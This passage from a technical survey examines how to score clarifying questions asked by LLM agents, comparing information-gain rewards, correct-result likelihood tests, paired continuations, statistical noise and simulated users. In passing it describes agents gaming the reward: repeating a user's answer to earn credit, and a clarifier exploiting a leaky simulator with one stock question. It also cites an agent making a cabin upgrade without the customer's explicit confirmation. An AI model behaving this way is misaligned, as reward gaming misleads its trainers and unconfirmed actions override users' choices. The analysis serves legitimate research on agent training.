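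Each estimate has a drawback. If the average over ten replies includes the actual one, the score cannot exceed log 10, or 2.303 nats. Leaving the actual reply out removes the cap, but if only one of the ten users is free until evening, the late flight's average probability across the other nine replies is zero and that user's score becomes infinite. Poole and colleagues developed these estimates for learning representations of data. Using them to replace InfoPO's placeholder is a proposal based on their mathematics, and Kong and colleagues did not test it.

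### Do high scores go to sensible actions?

A change in probabilities might come from confusion as easily as from good use of an answer. Kong and colleagues checked for this in τ²-Bench, a set of long customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They labelled the agent's actions after the episodes ended, so the labels did not affect training. A good action was a tool call that ran properly and did not repeat an earlier one, or a message with new content. Meaningless actions included invalid or repeated tool calls, empty messages, repeated questions and ending the conversation too early. A separate label covered informative failures, such as a reasonable search for an order that was not in the database.

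| Which action the label describes | Mean score, good | Mean score, meaningless |
|---|---|---|
| The action after the reply | 0.275 | 0.098 |
| The action after the reply, tool calls only | 0.553 | 0.110 |
| The action that prompted the reply | 0.380 | 0.017 |

The last row matters most for training, because InfoPO credits the action that prompted the reply. The medians, 0.247 and 0.012, show the same gap, so a few extreme scores do not explain it. Good actions were also more likely to lead to further good actions.

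These results show that the score does not mostly reward broken behaviour, but not that it picks out helpful questions. An action only has to be valid and new to be labelled "good", so it can still be wrong or unnecessary. For example, a question about airlines would count as good the first time the agent asked it, and so would a properly formatted booking of the wrong flight.

The high figure for tool calls probably has a simple cause too. If a customer gives an order number and the agent copies it into a search, the score is large because the model could hardly have guessed the number with the reply masked. Copying the number is usually right in customer service, but the score would be just as large if the agent had no need to look up the order.

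### Repeating the answer without acting on it

The same effect can reward an agent for repeating what the user said. Suppose the agent asks for the deadline, the user says noon, and the agent writes "Noon, thanks." before booking the early flight, which it would have booked whatever the deadline. With the answer masked, the policy might spread its probability evenly over twelve possible hours. The word "noon" then contributes log 12 = 2.485 nats. If the message has four tokens and the probabilities of the other three don't change, the score is 2.485 / 4 = 0.621, which is higher than the mean of 0.611 for the agent that uses every answer correctly. An agent could also get credit for asking about airlines by thanking the user and naming the airline.

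One remedy is to ignore messages to the user and score the next action that affects the task, such as a search or a booking. The test could also score only the parts of that action that determine the result, such as the flight number, and ignore a remarks field into which the agent might copy the deadline.

This remedy can fail when the agent explains its action before taking it. If it writes "The user must arrive by noon, so I will take the early flight" and then makes the booking, that sentence comes before the flight number in both versions of the history, so the policy can read the deadline there even when the user's answer is masked. The flight number is then almost certain either way, and a useful answer scores close to zero. The tester would also have to mask every place where the agent restated the answer or drew a conclusion from it. Both the remedy and this correction follow from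 how the score works, but Kong and colleagues did not try either.

### Small changes in long actions

Averaging over tokens makes an important change look small when the action is long. Suppose a booking call has 40 tokens and only one depends on the deadline. The surprising answer, which scored 1.204 when the booking was a single token, now scores 1.204 / 40 = 0.030. The four-token message that repeats "noon" scores about twenty times as much, even if the agent then ignores the deadline.

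Summing the differences instead of averaging them would restore the 1.204 and bring the score back in line with the quantity in the proofs. But a long action could then get a large score from many tiny shifts. If the placeholder changes the log-probability of each of 200 tokens by 0.01 nats, the total is 2 nats, which is more than the score for the answer about the deadline.

A more selective approach is to find the tokens that depend on the answer. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) uses a related calculation to find words that depend on distant parts of a text. It compares the probability a model gives each possible next word after seeing the full text with the probability it gives after seeing only the last part. In tests with questions about stories, seeing the full text raised the probability of the correct next word significantly more than that of the other words in the vocabulary. This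 supports using probability shifts to recognise words that depend on earlier information. However, the experiment compared different words for the same position, while applying the result to an agent would mean choosing between positions in an action.

That extension also has a risk. If the test keeps only the tokens whose probability rose and then averages the rise, it will show a positive effect even for an answer that did nothing, because some tokens always move up by chance. Choosing the tokens in advance by their role, such as the flight number in a booking call, would be safer. This suggestion also rests on reasoning, and Kong and colleagues' work includes no experiment that tests it.

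### Answers that the agent uses later

The test measures an answer's effect on only the next action, but an agent often needs an answer several steps later. Suppose the agent asks for the deadline, opens the booking form, and then chooses the right flight. The agent would have opened the form whatever the user said, so the deadline question scores zero. When the test is applied to the flight choice, it masks only the most recent reply, the message that the form has opened. The deadline is still visible in the history, so the choice hardly changes and the deadline question still gets no credit.

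This case also shows the gap in the theorem about the minimum score. With two equally likely deadlines and an agent that never fails, the theorem requires a total of at least log 2, or 0.693 nats. The agent in this example always books the right flight, but its total in the idealised version of the score is zero, because the deadline does not affect the opening of the form and the form always opens in the same way. The proof divides the information in each action into a part from the newest reply and a part from earlier ones. It then drops the earlier part, which includes any delayed use of a reply, because those replies are already in the history. The preceding step of the proof keeps both parts and gives a limit that does hold for this agent.

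One remedy is to keep the deadline masked while scoring the next several actions, and to credit the question with the total. In the example, opening the form would add nothing and the booking would add 0.611 on average. Lowe and colleagues recommended measuring a message's effect over a limited number of later steps, but left the details to future work.

*AgentOPSD* (2026) offers some indirect support. Its training method compares a student model with a teacher model that has access to retrieved skills, and assigns credit based on the gap between them. The gap at a single turn was unreliable, and the method identified the important turns more precisely when it accumulated the gaps into a running belief about the outcome and gave credit for changes in that belief. The finding is only an analogy, because the teacher's extra information was a set of skills rather than a user's answer.

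Measuring an answer's effect on later actions makes leaks more likely. After hearing the deadline, the agent may search for flights that land before noon, and both the search and its results reveal the deadline. Masking only the user's words would then make the question look useless. Masking everything that followed from them would leave large gaps in the history, which might make the policy behave strangely. For answers with long-lasting effects, running the episode again without the question is cleaner but takes much more compute.

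### Changes for the worse

The test measures how much an answer changed the next action, and a harmful change counts as much as a helpful one. An agent that understands the deadline but confuses the two flights might book the late flight for every user with a morning deadline and the early flight for everyone else. Its bookings depend on the answers as completely as those of the agent that gets every flight right, so the mutual information is the same, 0.611 nats, even though every booking is wrong.

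The result can be even worse with a placeholder. Suppose the masked probabilities are still 0.7 for the early flight and 0.3 for the late one. The score is now 1.204 for seven users in ten, because the agent makes the booking that looked unlikely without the answer, and 0.357 for the other three. The mean is 0.950, well above the 0.611 for an agent that makes no mistakes.

No choice of tokens or placeholder can fix this, because the calculation doesn't take into account what the user wanted. Kong and colleagues combine the score with the final reward during training, which penalises the wrong bookings but doesn't correct the scores of the individual questions. Correcting those scores requires knowing the right result. If the test scored the right flight instead of the flight the agent booked, the confused agent's scores would all be negative, because each answer makes the right booking less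 likely. Li and colleagues take this approach with a measure called Counterfactual Information Gain, which scores how much a clarification helped.

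## Did the answer make the correct result more likely?

The result-likelihood test also scores fixed text with and without the user's answer, but the text is the known correct result instead of the agent's next action. This lets the test separate helpful answers from harmful ones and credit an answer that the agent uses several steps later. For example, the right flight depends on the deadline even if the agent opens a form before booking. The agent can't raise its score by repeating the user's words after the reply, because it doesn't write the scored text.

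### Counterfactual Information Gain

Li and colleagues use this test in a training method called CIGAsk. Let h be the history before the question, q the question, u the user's reply and y* the correct answer. The score is

IG = log P_ref(y* | h, q, u) − log P_ref(y* | h, q, ∅),

where ∅ marks the missing reply and P_ref is the probability under a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed while the agent's change. The dataset already supplies y* for the final reward, so nobody has to label individual questions.

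In the paper's example, the user wants the operating loss carryforward for 2019, which is 73,260. An untrained agent asked for more context, got the same request in different words, and gave a wrong figure. The trained agent asked which period the user meant and answered correctly. Suppose that without the user's reply, the frozen model gives 73,260 a probability of 0.4, a number invented for illustration.

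| User's reply | Probability of 73,260 with the reply | Score | Score after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 2019 | 0.9 | +0.811 | +0.811 |
| Repeats the request | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Says 2018 by mistake | 0.05 | −2.079 | −0.5 |

The last column shows Li and colleagues' limits, −0.5 and 2.0 nats. A reply reaches the upper limit if it multiplies the probability of the correct answer by about 7.4, and the lower limit if it reduces that probability by about 39 per cent.

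A low score may reflect a bad reply to a good question, because simulated users sometimes give misleading replies. Li and colleagues checked two small models as simulated users on eight ambiguous requests. Qwen2.5-7B's replies matched the user's intent all eight times, but Qwen2.5-3B's matched it only once. In one case, the agent sensibly asked which expense the user meant. The user's hidden goal concerned selling and administrative costs, but the 3B model replied "research and development".

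Clipping stops one bad reply from dominating an update, but it also means the score penalizes misleading replies too little. Suppose the simulator gives a correct reply for two of every three users with a morning deadline and says "free until evening" for the third, and the frozen model treats every reply as true. The average clipped score is (2 × 0.357 − 0.5) / 3 = +0.071, even though the average probability of the right flight has fallen from 0.7 to 0.667.

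An error followed by a correction can earn more than a correct reply. If the user says 2018 and then, after a second question, 2019, the probability falls from 0.4 to 0.05 and then rises to 0.9. The clipped scores are −0.5 and 2.0, which add up to 1.5, while a correct first reply earns 0.811. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with raw likelihood differences and credits a step only for raising the likelihood above its previous peak. Under that rule, the error would earn nothing and the correction would earn 0.811.

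### Scoring with the model in training

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, or IGPO, apply a related score to agents that search the web. After each turn t, they calculate

p_t = exp[ (1/L) Σ_j log π(y*_j | h_t, y*_<j) ],

where π is the model in training, h_t is the history up to that turn, and L is the number of tokens in the correct answer. The turn's score is p_t − p_(t−1). The method treats this score as a fixed number, so training cannot raise it directly by adjusting the probabilities inside the formula.

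The subtraction uses probabilities, not their logarithms. If the right booking is a single token, learning the deadline scores 0.3 for a user who needs the early flight and 0.7 for one who needs the late flight. The average is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, which equals the rise in success from 58 to 100 per cent for the agent that samples its booking. The two figures no longer match when the booking is longer, because p_t is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the late booking has five tokens and only one is uncertain, with probability 0.3, p_t starts at 0.786 and the user's answer can raise it by at most 0.214.

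*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes IGPO's score as a difference of log-probabilities, which does not match the formula that Wang and colleagues published in 2025. The choice between log-probabilities and probabilities matters most for unlikely results. *TRACE* (2026) compares a result whose log-probability per token rises from −5.1 to −5.0 with one that rises from −0.2 to −0.1. Both log-probabilities rise by 0.1, but the corresponding probabilities rise by about 0.0006 and 0.086. TRACE therefore measures how much of the original gap a turn closes.

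### Scoring the user's goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a separate model, the clarifier, to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. They use a written description of the user's goal in place of a correct answer. A question's score is the description's average log-probability per token after the question and reply, minus its average before them, both computed under the clarifier's current weights.

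In one case, a customer wants to exchange sneakers and pay any difference with a particular gift card. Asking for the payment method raised the average from −3.265 to −2.615, a score of 0.650. Asking the customer to confirm the colour and size she had already given lowered the average from −3.265 to −3.319, a score of −0.054. Asking no question scores zero, so the redundant question did slightly worse.

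A goal description may contain details that don't affect the decision. If it names the user's favourite airline, Deng and colleagues' score will be high for a question about airlines, even when both flights are on that airline. CIGAsk would score the same question at about zero, because the reply doesn't affect which flight is right. Deng and colleagues' score is therefore closer to information gain than to the value of information. The difference disappears when identifying the goal is the whole task, as in Twenty Questions, which *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) uses with a similar score.

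| | Text scored | Scoring model | What the comparison removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk (Li and colleagues) | Correct answer | Frozen | The reply only |
| IGPO (Wang and colleagues) | Correct answer | In training | The whole turn |
| Deng and colleagues | User's goal | In training | The question and the reply |

The last column matters when a question contains a guess. Suppose the agent asks "Do you mean 2019?" and the user says yes. The question alone might raise the probability of 73,260 from 0.4 to 0.7, and the reply might then raise it to 0.9. CIGAsk credits only the second step, log(0.9/0.7) = 0.251, while a logarithmic score that removes both question and reply gives 0.811. Removing the whole turn, as IGPO does, may also credit a search for a correct guess the agent wrote down before searching, because the turn includes the agent's written reasoning.

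*IG-Search* (2026) replaces the real search results with randomly sampled ones and subtracts the resulting average log-probability. If half the random replies in the carryforward example said 2018 and half said 2019, the correct reply would score 1.445 instead of 0.811. That baseline includes the harm done by wrong replies, so the score measures something different from a comparison with no reply.

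### A frozen scorer or the current one

The confused agent from the previous section books the late flight for users who need the early one, and the early flight for users who need the late one. The choice of scoring model determines whether the test detects this. Suppose that without the answer, every model in the table gives the early flight a probability of 0.7 and the late one 0.3. After the answer, the frozen model, which interprets deadlines well, gives the right flight 0.9, while the confused agent gives it 0.1.

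| Scoring model | User needs the early flight | User needs the late flight | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | +0.251 | +1.099 | +0.506 |
| Current agent, ignores answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Current agent, confuses the flights | −1.946 | −1.099 | −1.692 |

Scoring with the frozen model credits the deadline question regardless of what the agent does with the reply. With the current model, the score depends on how well the agent can use the reply, which brings it closer to policy-relative value. Deng and colleagues prefer the current model, arguing that the reward should reflect how the clarifier's own beliefs change.

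But if an agent can't yet use answers, scoring with the current model gives it no credit for good questions, which could reinforce the self-locking that Zou and colleagues describe. Scoring with a frozen model would still reward those questions, giving the agent a reason to keep asking while it learned to use the answers.

Li and colleagues object that a current scorer drifts. Some of this drift is appropriate, because the deadline question is worth less once the agent can infer the deadline from other clues, but some comes only from changes in the model's general confidence. The drift may do less damage than it seems to, because CIGAsk and IGPO both rescale scores within a group of attempts at the same task, and the same weights can score the whole group. Drift then causes problems mainly when it changes which questions score highest.

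Li and colleagues tested the choice directly by training one agent with each scorer. Answer quality, measured by word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 with the frozen scorer and 0.607 with the current one. In episodes where the agent asked something, the figures were 0.768 and 0.359. The agent trained with the current scorer asked about only 23 per cent of ambiguous requests, against 87 per cent for the agent trained with the frozen one. These differences are large, but they come from a single random seed and don't establish that drift was the cause.

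Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence on another task in *C-MIG*, where they trained agents to retrieve medical documents before making a diagnosis. The average result over four sets of cases was 24.72 with a frozen 3B model as the scorer and 21.26 when the policy scored itself. Most of the gap came from cases like those in training, but self-scoring did better on urology consultations, 21.61 against 18.38. A frozen 32B model raised the average only to 25.17, and a medical model of the same size reached 25.16, so the scorer did not need to be a medical expert. Miao and colleagues warn that a frozen scorer can pass its clinical blind spots on to the reward.

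On balance, the evidence favours a frozen scorer for training, but current scorers can also work. Deng and colleagues used one to train a clarifier that raised the average success rate of five different agents from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent. A frozen scorer is unsuitable for measuring whether a question helped a particular agent when that agent uses answers differently than the scorer does.

### Tasks with more than one right result

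The test needs a known correct result, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use in open-ended tasks. Even simple tasks can have several acceptable results. Suppose either of two morning flights, at six and at seven, would suit the user and a late flight would not, but the dataset lists only the six o'clock flight as correct. Before the user replies, the model assigns a probability of 0.35 to each morning flight and 0.3 to the late flight. The user then says she needs to arrive by noon and slightly prefers seven, which changes the probabilities to 0.1 for six, 0.9 for seven and zero for the late flight. The reply has ruled out the only wrong choice, but its score is log(0.1/0.35) = −1.253. Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable flights would give log(1/0.7) = +0.357, but someone would have to list those flights.

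*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) scores questions in open-domain conversations by counting the pieces of relevant information each one obtains. It caps the credit for a single question and adds an estimate of what the question makes possible later. Counting information avoids tying the score to one wording, but a plain count gives a minor detail as much weight as a decisive one.

Long tasks with tools often have no single correct text, because several sequences of searches and updates can leave a reservation in the right state. Scoring the user's goal avoids this problem, but an agent can understand the goal without completing the task correctly. Deng and colleagues describe a customer who set a $600 limit for a cabin upgrade without making clear whether it covered the upgrade or the whole trip. The clarifier's question resolved the ambiguity, but the agent had already made the upgrade without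 the customer's explicit confirmation. A score based on the goal could credit that exchange despite the violation.

### Replies that give the result away

If a simulated user reveals the answer, almost any question will look valuable. Li and colleagues therefore do not let their simulated user mention figures or computed values. It must answer only what the agent asked, in fewer than 20 words, and ask for a more specific question if the agent's is vague.

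Deng and colleagues' standard user simulator disclosed the next part of its goal when asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", and the clarifier soon learned to ask little else. The researchers switched to a strict simulator for training, which answers such questions with "No, that's all." This prevents the clarifier from relying on that question, but it is somewhat less realistic, since a real customer might respond to an open question with something useful.

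### Rises that change no decision

Asking whether a trip is for business never changes the booking, but the question still gets a small positive logarithmic score, 0.024 nats on average. The score increases with better predictions even when the choice stays the same. A request for permission has the opposite problem, because it scores zero if the user's approval doesn't change which flight is correct.

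Miao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.977 between diagnostic accuracy and the likelihood gain from the agent's summaries of medical documents. They calculated it across 180 training steps, during which accuracy rose steadily, so any quantity that rose over the same period would also correlate with accuracy. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that a particular gain in likelihood led to a correct diagnosis.

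*TreeHCA* (2026) uses the likelihood of the correct answer as a computable substitute for the agent's chance of success. When a turn lowers that likelihood, the method returns to the history before that turn and collects alternatives, making it possible to compare what the agent actually does from the same starting point.

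## Would the agent have succeeded without asking?

Huang and colleagues base CLEAT on the paired-continuation test, which compares final scores with and without the question. The test does not require a single correct text, and it counts an answer's benefit whether the agent uses the answer immediately or ten steps later. An answer that confuses the agent lowers the question's value.

### Running one episode both ways

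CLEAT starts from a point in an episode, with a history h and a simulated user whose hidden goal is G. A fixed procedure lists up to six things the agent could ask about, either by taking them from the information fields the task defines or by prompting a frozen model to list what is missing. The procedure has access to the conversation but not to G.

Suppose CLEAT selects the arrival deadline. In the branch that Huang and colleagues call QUERY, a template turns this into a question, the simulated user replies, and the policy continues to the end of the episode with the exchange in its history. In the other branch, PASS, the policy continues directly from h. Each continuation's score is the task reward minus the cost of every question in it, including any the policy asks by itself. With K_z continuations in the QUERY branch and K_p in the PASS branch, the estimated value of asking about z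 is

ĝ(h, z) = (1/K_z) Σ_k U_(z,k) − (1/K_p) Σ_j U_(PASS,j),

where each U is the score of one continuation.

For one user, the estimate averages out to Q(h, z; G) − V(h; G), the expected score with the question minus the expected score without it. In the flight example, the difference is 0 for a user with a morning deadline and 1 for a user who is free until evening, provided the agent heeds the answer. Averaging over the users who could have produced the same history gives the residual query value:

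E[ĝ | h] = E_(G|h)[Q(h, z; G) − V(h; G)] = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

A comparison with one hidden goal measures the gain for only one kind of user, no matter how many continuations it includes. CLEAT averages over users by training a predictor on the estimates from many episodes.

Mistakes unrelated to the question do less damage here than under GRPO with a final reward. Suppose the agent enters the wrong date in one booking out of five, whether or not it asked. The expected score falls from 1.0 to 0.8 with the question and from 0.7 to 0.56 without it. The question's value stays positive but drops from 0.3 to 0.24, because the answer makes no difference in bookings with the wrong date.

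### What has to stay the same

Comparing episodes in which the agent asked with episodes in which it did not can be misleading, because agents tend to ask in different situations from those in which they act. Suppose an agent asks about every unclear request and then succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and handles clear requests without asking and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Its questions appear to lower success by 15 percentage points, even if it would have succeeded on only half of the unclear requests without them. Starting the asking and non-asking branches from the same history removes this error.

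The two branches also need the same hidden goal, because two users can send the same request and need different flights. If each branch had its own user, an agent that ignored every answer and always booked the early flight would get different scores in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of pairs, even though asking had no effect. These differences would average out to zero over many pairs, but sharing the goal prevents them.

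Trainers also must not look at the user's goal when choosing which question to test. If they tested the deadline question only on users who need the late flight, its average value would be 1 instead of 0.3. Huang and colleagues' proof assumes that the choice depends only on the visible history, so that users appear in their natural proportions.

Third, the policy must be the same in both branches. If the QUERY continuations came from a newer version of the agent that had learned to enter dates correctly, the question would get credit for that improvement. CLEAT therefore updates the policy only after collecting both branches.

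Khebour and Krishnaswamy also give both branches the same random seeds, so that chance affects them in the same way. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows that this reduces noise only if the same seeds tend to produce good or bad results in both branches, because the variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. The benefit may be small in a long conversation, because once the user's reply enters one history, the two texts diverge and the same random number may select unrelated words. CLEAT samples its continuations independently.

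### Three meanings of "without"

In the branch without the question, the tester can block only that question, block all further questions, or let the policy continue freely. CLEAT lets it continue freely, so the agent in the PASS branch may still ask for the deadline on its own.

Suppose the agent would ask for the deadline 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that, if it could not ask for the deadline, half the time it would ask an equally useful question, such as when the user's first meeting starts. The agent always succeeds if it knows the deadline, and succeeds 70 per cent of the time if it doesn't.

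| Rule for the branch without the question | Expected score in that branch | Value of the deadline question |
|---|---|---|
| Let the policy continue freely | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Block this question | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Block all further questions | 0.70 | 0.30 |

All three values are correct, but they measure different things. Free continuation measures what an added question contributes beyond what the agent would do anyway. A value of 0.03 means that making the agent ask every time, instead of nine times in ten, would raise its success rate by three percentage points. The deadline could still be important, because the agent already asks about it most of the time. Similarly, a value of zero could mean that a question is useless, or that it is useful and the agent always asks it.

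Statisticians interpret similar effects this way in studies of health apps. In a micro-randomised trial, an app decides at random, many times for each participant, whether to send a prompt such as a reminder to exercise. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains that the sign of the measured effect shows whether to send prompts more or less often than the trial did.

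To test whether a question the agent chose was worth asking, the tester should block that question and leave the agent free to do anything else. With no block, the agent would usually ask it again, and the comparison would show almost no difference. Blocking all further questions tests whether the agent should be able to ask at all, and gives the deadline question credit for information the agent could have obtained in another way.

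The block must also cover the agent's later decisions. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) defines the effect of changing a single decision and leaving all later ones to the original policy. Under that rule, an agent that could not ask for the deadline now could ask one message later, and the test would measure only the effect of the delay. The tester can apply a lasting block by discarding any output that asks for the deadline and sampling another, but must then decide which questions count as asking for it. If asking about the first meeting counts, the value in the middle row rises from 0.15 to 0.30. The tester should also keep the agent's own wording in the branch with the question, because the agent may have phrased it badly and CLEAT's template measures the value of asking about a topic.

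Khebour and Krishnaswamy blocked all further questions. They copied the environment at each step of 150 training episodes and compared answering immediately with asking once and then answering. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) uses the same design for health apps. It compares sending a prompt now with sending none, and allows no more prompts for a set period in either case.

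This design undervalues a question that leads to another. Suppose four objects fit a customer's description and each question halves the number. Under Khebour and Krishnaswamy's scoring, a guess among four earns −0.5 on average. Asking once and then guessing between two earns −0.1, a gain of 0.4 over guessing immediately. If the agent may ask a second question, it finds the object and earns 0.8, a gain of 1.3. The researchers used their comparisons only for the initial training of a small network that chooses between asking and answering. The network earned an average reward of 0.881 after this training, and 0.940 after reinforcement learning in which it could ask up to three questions.

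A report of a question's value should state what the agent may do after asking and what it may do instead of asking. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2024) includes both in its definition of the effect, which specifies the rule for later prompts in both arms of the comparison.

### How many comparisons it takes

The randomness of the continuations makes each estimate noisy. Huang and colleagues give its variance for one history and one goal as

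Var(ĝ) = σ_z² / K_z + σ_P² / K_p,

where σ_z² and σ_P² are the variances of a single continuation's score with and without the question. When the score is 0 or 1 and the agent succeeds about half the time, each variance is 0.25. Two continuations in each branch, which is close to CLEAT's budget, give 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.5.

Two continuations per branch are too few to judge a single question. If the agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time whether or not it asks, the question will look helpful 31 per cent of the time and harmful equally often. A question that raises the chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent will look helpful only 56 per cent of the time. To estimate the gain for one history and one goal to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence, the tester would need about 190 continuations in each branch.

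Averaging over many histories works better. With 16 histories, the number CLEAT uses in each training step, the standard error falls to 0.5 / √16 = 0.125. With 400, it falls to 0.025. These figures cover only the randomness of the continuations. The true gain also differs from one history to another, which matters if the average is to apply to new tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for tests of language models. Applied to n histories with K continuations in each branch, it becomes

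Var(average) = (Var(true gain) + sampling variance / K) / n,

where the sampling variance here is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Suppose the true gain has a standard deviation of 0.3 across histories.

| Histories | Standard error from sampling alone | With variation between histories | With unlimited continuations per history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.146 | 0.075 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.015 |

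With 16 histories, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.29 to each side of the average gain, so an average gain of 0.3 would be barely distinguishable from zero. With 400 histories, it extends about 0.06. The deadline question has a residual value of 0.03 for the agent that usually asks it anyway. Detecting a gain that small would take about 1,450 histories, and even then the interval would exclude zero only about half the time.

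The last column shows the limit of repeating continuations. To estimate an average from a fixed number of continuations, it is better to spread them over more histories. With 1,600 continuations, 400 histories with two per branch give a standard error of 0.029, while 100 histories with eight per branch give 0.039. Repetition still helps when new histories are hard to obtain. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when comparing two models, randomness in their answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of test items. The same may be true of agents' questions, which the paper did not study.

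The histories also need to be independent. Four hundred histories from 40 tasks contain less information than 400 from separate tasks, because histories from the same task tend to produce similar gains. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping roughly tripled the standard error on one reading comprehension test. CLEAT adds another dependence because it compares two questions against the same PASS continuations. If the agent succeeds half the time and CLEAT runs two PASS continuations, both will fail a quarter of the time, and then neither question can receive a negative estimate. Huang and colleagues note that this shared noise cancels when comparing the questions with each other, but not when comparing either question with proceeding without asking.

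Making the agent always choose its most likely output would remove the sampling noise, but Miller advises against this because it changes the model being tested. In the flight example, it would raise the agent's success rate without the deadline from 58 to 70 per cent, and so lower the value of asking about the deadline from 0.42 to 0.3.

### Rare and costly mistakes

A question that prevents a rare disaster can be very valuable and still appear useless in a fairly large test. Suppose asking the user to confirm a purchase averts a disaster in 1 per cent of cases, the disaster would lower the score by 100, and asking lowers it by 0.1. The question is then worth 0.01 × 100 − 0.1 = 0.9 on average. But the chance that 100 pairs include no such case is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so in more than a third of tests of that size, the question would show no benefit and its estimated value would be −0.1.

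It takes about 300 pairs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the disaster at least once. Estimating its frequency with a standard error of one fifth of its value takes about 2,500 pairs, of which about 25 would be expected to contain the disaster. If a test of 100 pairs shows no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, and at that rate the question would be worth 2.9.

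Testers can reduce these numbers by including more at-risk users and then correcting the average. If at-risk users make up 1 per cent of the real population but half the pairs, their average gain should get a weight of 0.01 and everyone else's a weight of 0.99. This correction is necessary because the selection now depends on the hidden goal, a case that Huang and colleagues' proof does not cover. The correction also requires a good estimate of how common the risk is, and the method can find only disasters that designers have built into the environment.

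An agent can also ask whenever an error would be hard to undo, even if no benefit from asking has been measured. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, describe earlier work on robots that request help in potentially irreversible states. An agent could likewise ask before buying a non-refundable ticket. Many of these questions will change nothing, so designers have to justify the rule by the size of the possible loss rather than by a typical paired comparison.

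### How the value moves during training

Huang and colleagues separate the change in a question's policy-relative value between versions t and t + 1 of the policy into two parts:

g_(t+1) − g_t = (Q_(t+1) − Q_t) − (V_(t+1) − V_t).

The first part is the change in the expected score with the question, and the second is the change without it. The value rises if the agent gets better at using the answer, but also if it gets worse at working without one.

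| What training changed | Score with the question | Score without it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| The agent uses answers better | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| The agent does worse unaided | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| The agent makes fewer mistakes in both cases | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The second and third rows have the same value, although one agent improved and the other got worse. Anyone tracking a question's value during training should therefore record both scores as well as their difference.

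Two examples from Huang and colleagues show how training can change each score. In one, the user asks for a program that reads a table from a file and calculates an average, without naming the column. Before training, the agent wrote a program that always used the first column. After training, it wrote one that let the user choose a column by name, so there was less need to ask. In the other example, the user wants "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained agent copied this preference into a malformed search, while the trained agent found an itinerary that satisfied it. Asking became more valuable because the agent made better use of the reply. The researchers selected these examples and ran only two continuations per branch for each, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

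Under free continuation, the residual value also falls as the agent learns to ask the question by itself. The deadline question has a residual value of 0.15 if the agent already asks it half the time, 0.03 if it asks 90 per cent of the time, and zero if it always asks. Blocking all further questions would give 0.3 in all three cases. A falling residual value may therefore mean that training has worked.

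Huang and colleagues tracked the average measured value while training on two sets of tasks, one with missing information and one with false premises. The smoothed average stayed positive in both. But CLEAT selects new histories and questions throughout training, so this average does not show what happened to any particular question. A clearer check would save a set of histories and hidden goals, then repeat the comparison on them with each version of the agent. Sixteen histories would be too few to reliably detect the rise from 0.10 to 0.25. With two continuations per branch and success near 50 per cent, the standard error of a change between two versions is about 0.18 for 16 histories and 0.035 for 400.

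### The user in the test

Both branches depend on a simulated user, so the result holds for real users only to the extent that the simulation resembles them. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, a frozen model compares each question with a list of known obstacles. It returns a fixed solution if the question addresses one of them and "irrelevant question" otherwise. This makes scoring consistent, but a sensible question about something missing from the list would appear worthless in a paired test.

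*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The models were too cooperative, gave complete information early and showed little genuine uncertainty. Agents succeeded more often with the models than with people.

These faults can bias a question's value in either direction. If the simulated user always states the deadline when asked but real users give a usable answer only 70 per cent of the time, the simulation overestimates the question's value at 0.3, when the true value is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the simulated user mentions the deadline unprompted in half of the PASS continuations, the expected score there rises to 0.85 and the simulation underestimates the question's value at 0.15. Evidence that simulated users make agents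 look better therefore does not show whether they inflate the value of questions.

The error may also vary between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap widened with age. Running more continuations would not correct this error, because they would repeat the same simulated behaviour.

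Questions can affect real users in ways that a simulation built only to answer them will miss. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people who received clarifying questions spent less time reviewing the result and were more willing to use it unchanged. They were also more likely to leave an error in place if it concerned something the model had asked about. Suppose an agent enters the wrong date in 10 per cent of bookings, and users catch 80 per cent of these errors if it asked nothing but only 50 per cent if it asked a question. The reduced checking lowers the success rate by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03, which would cancel a gain of 0.03 measured in simulation.

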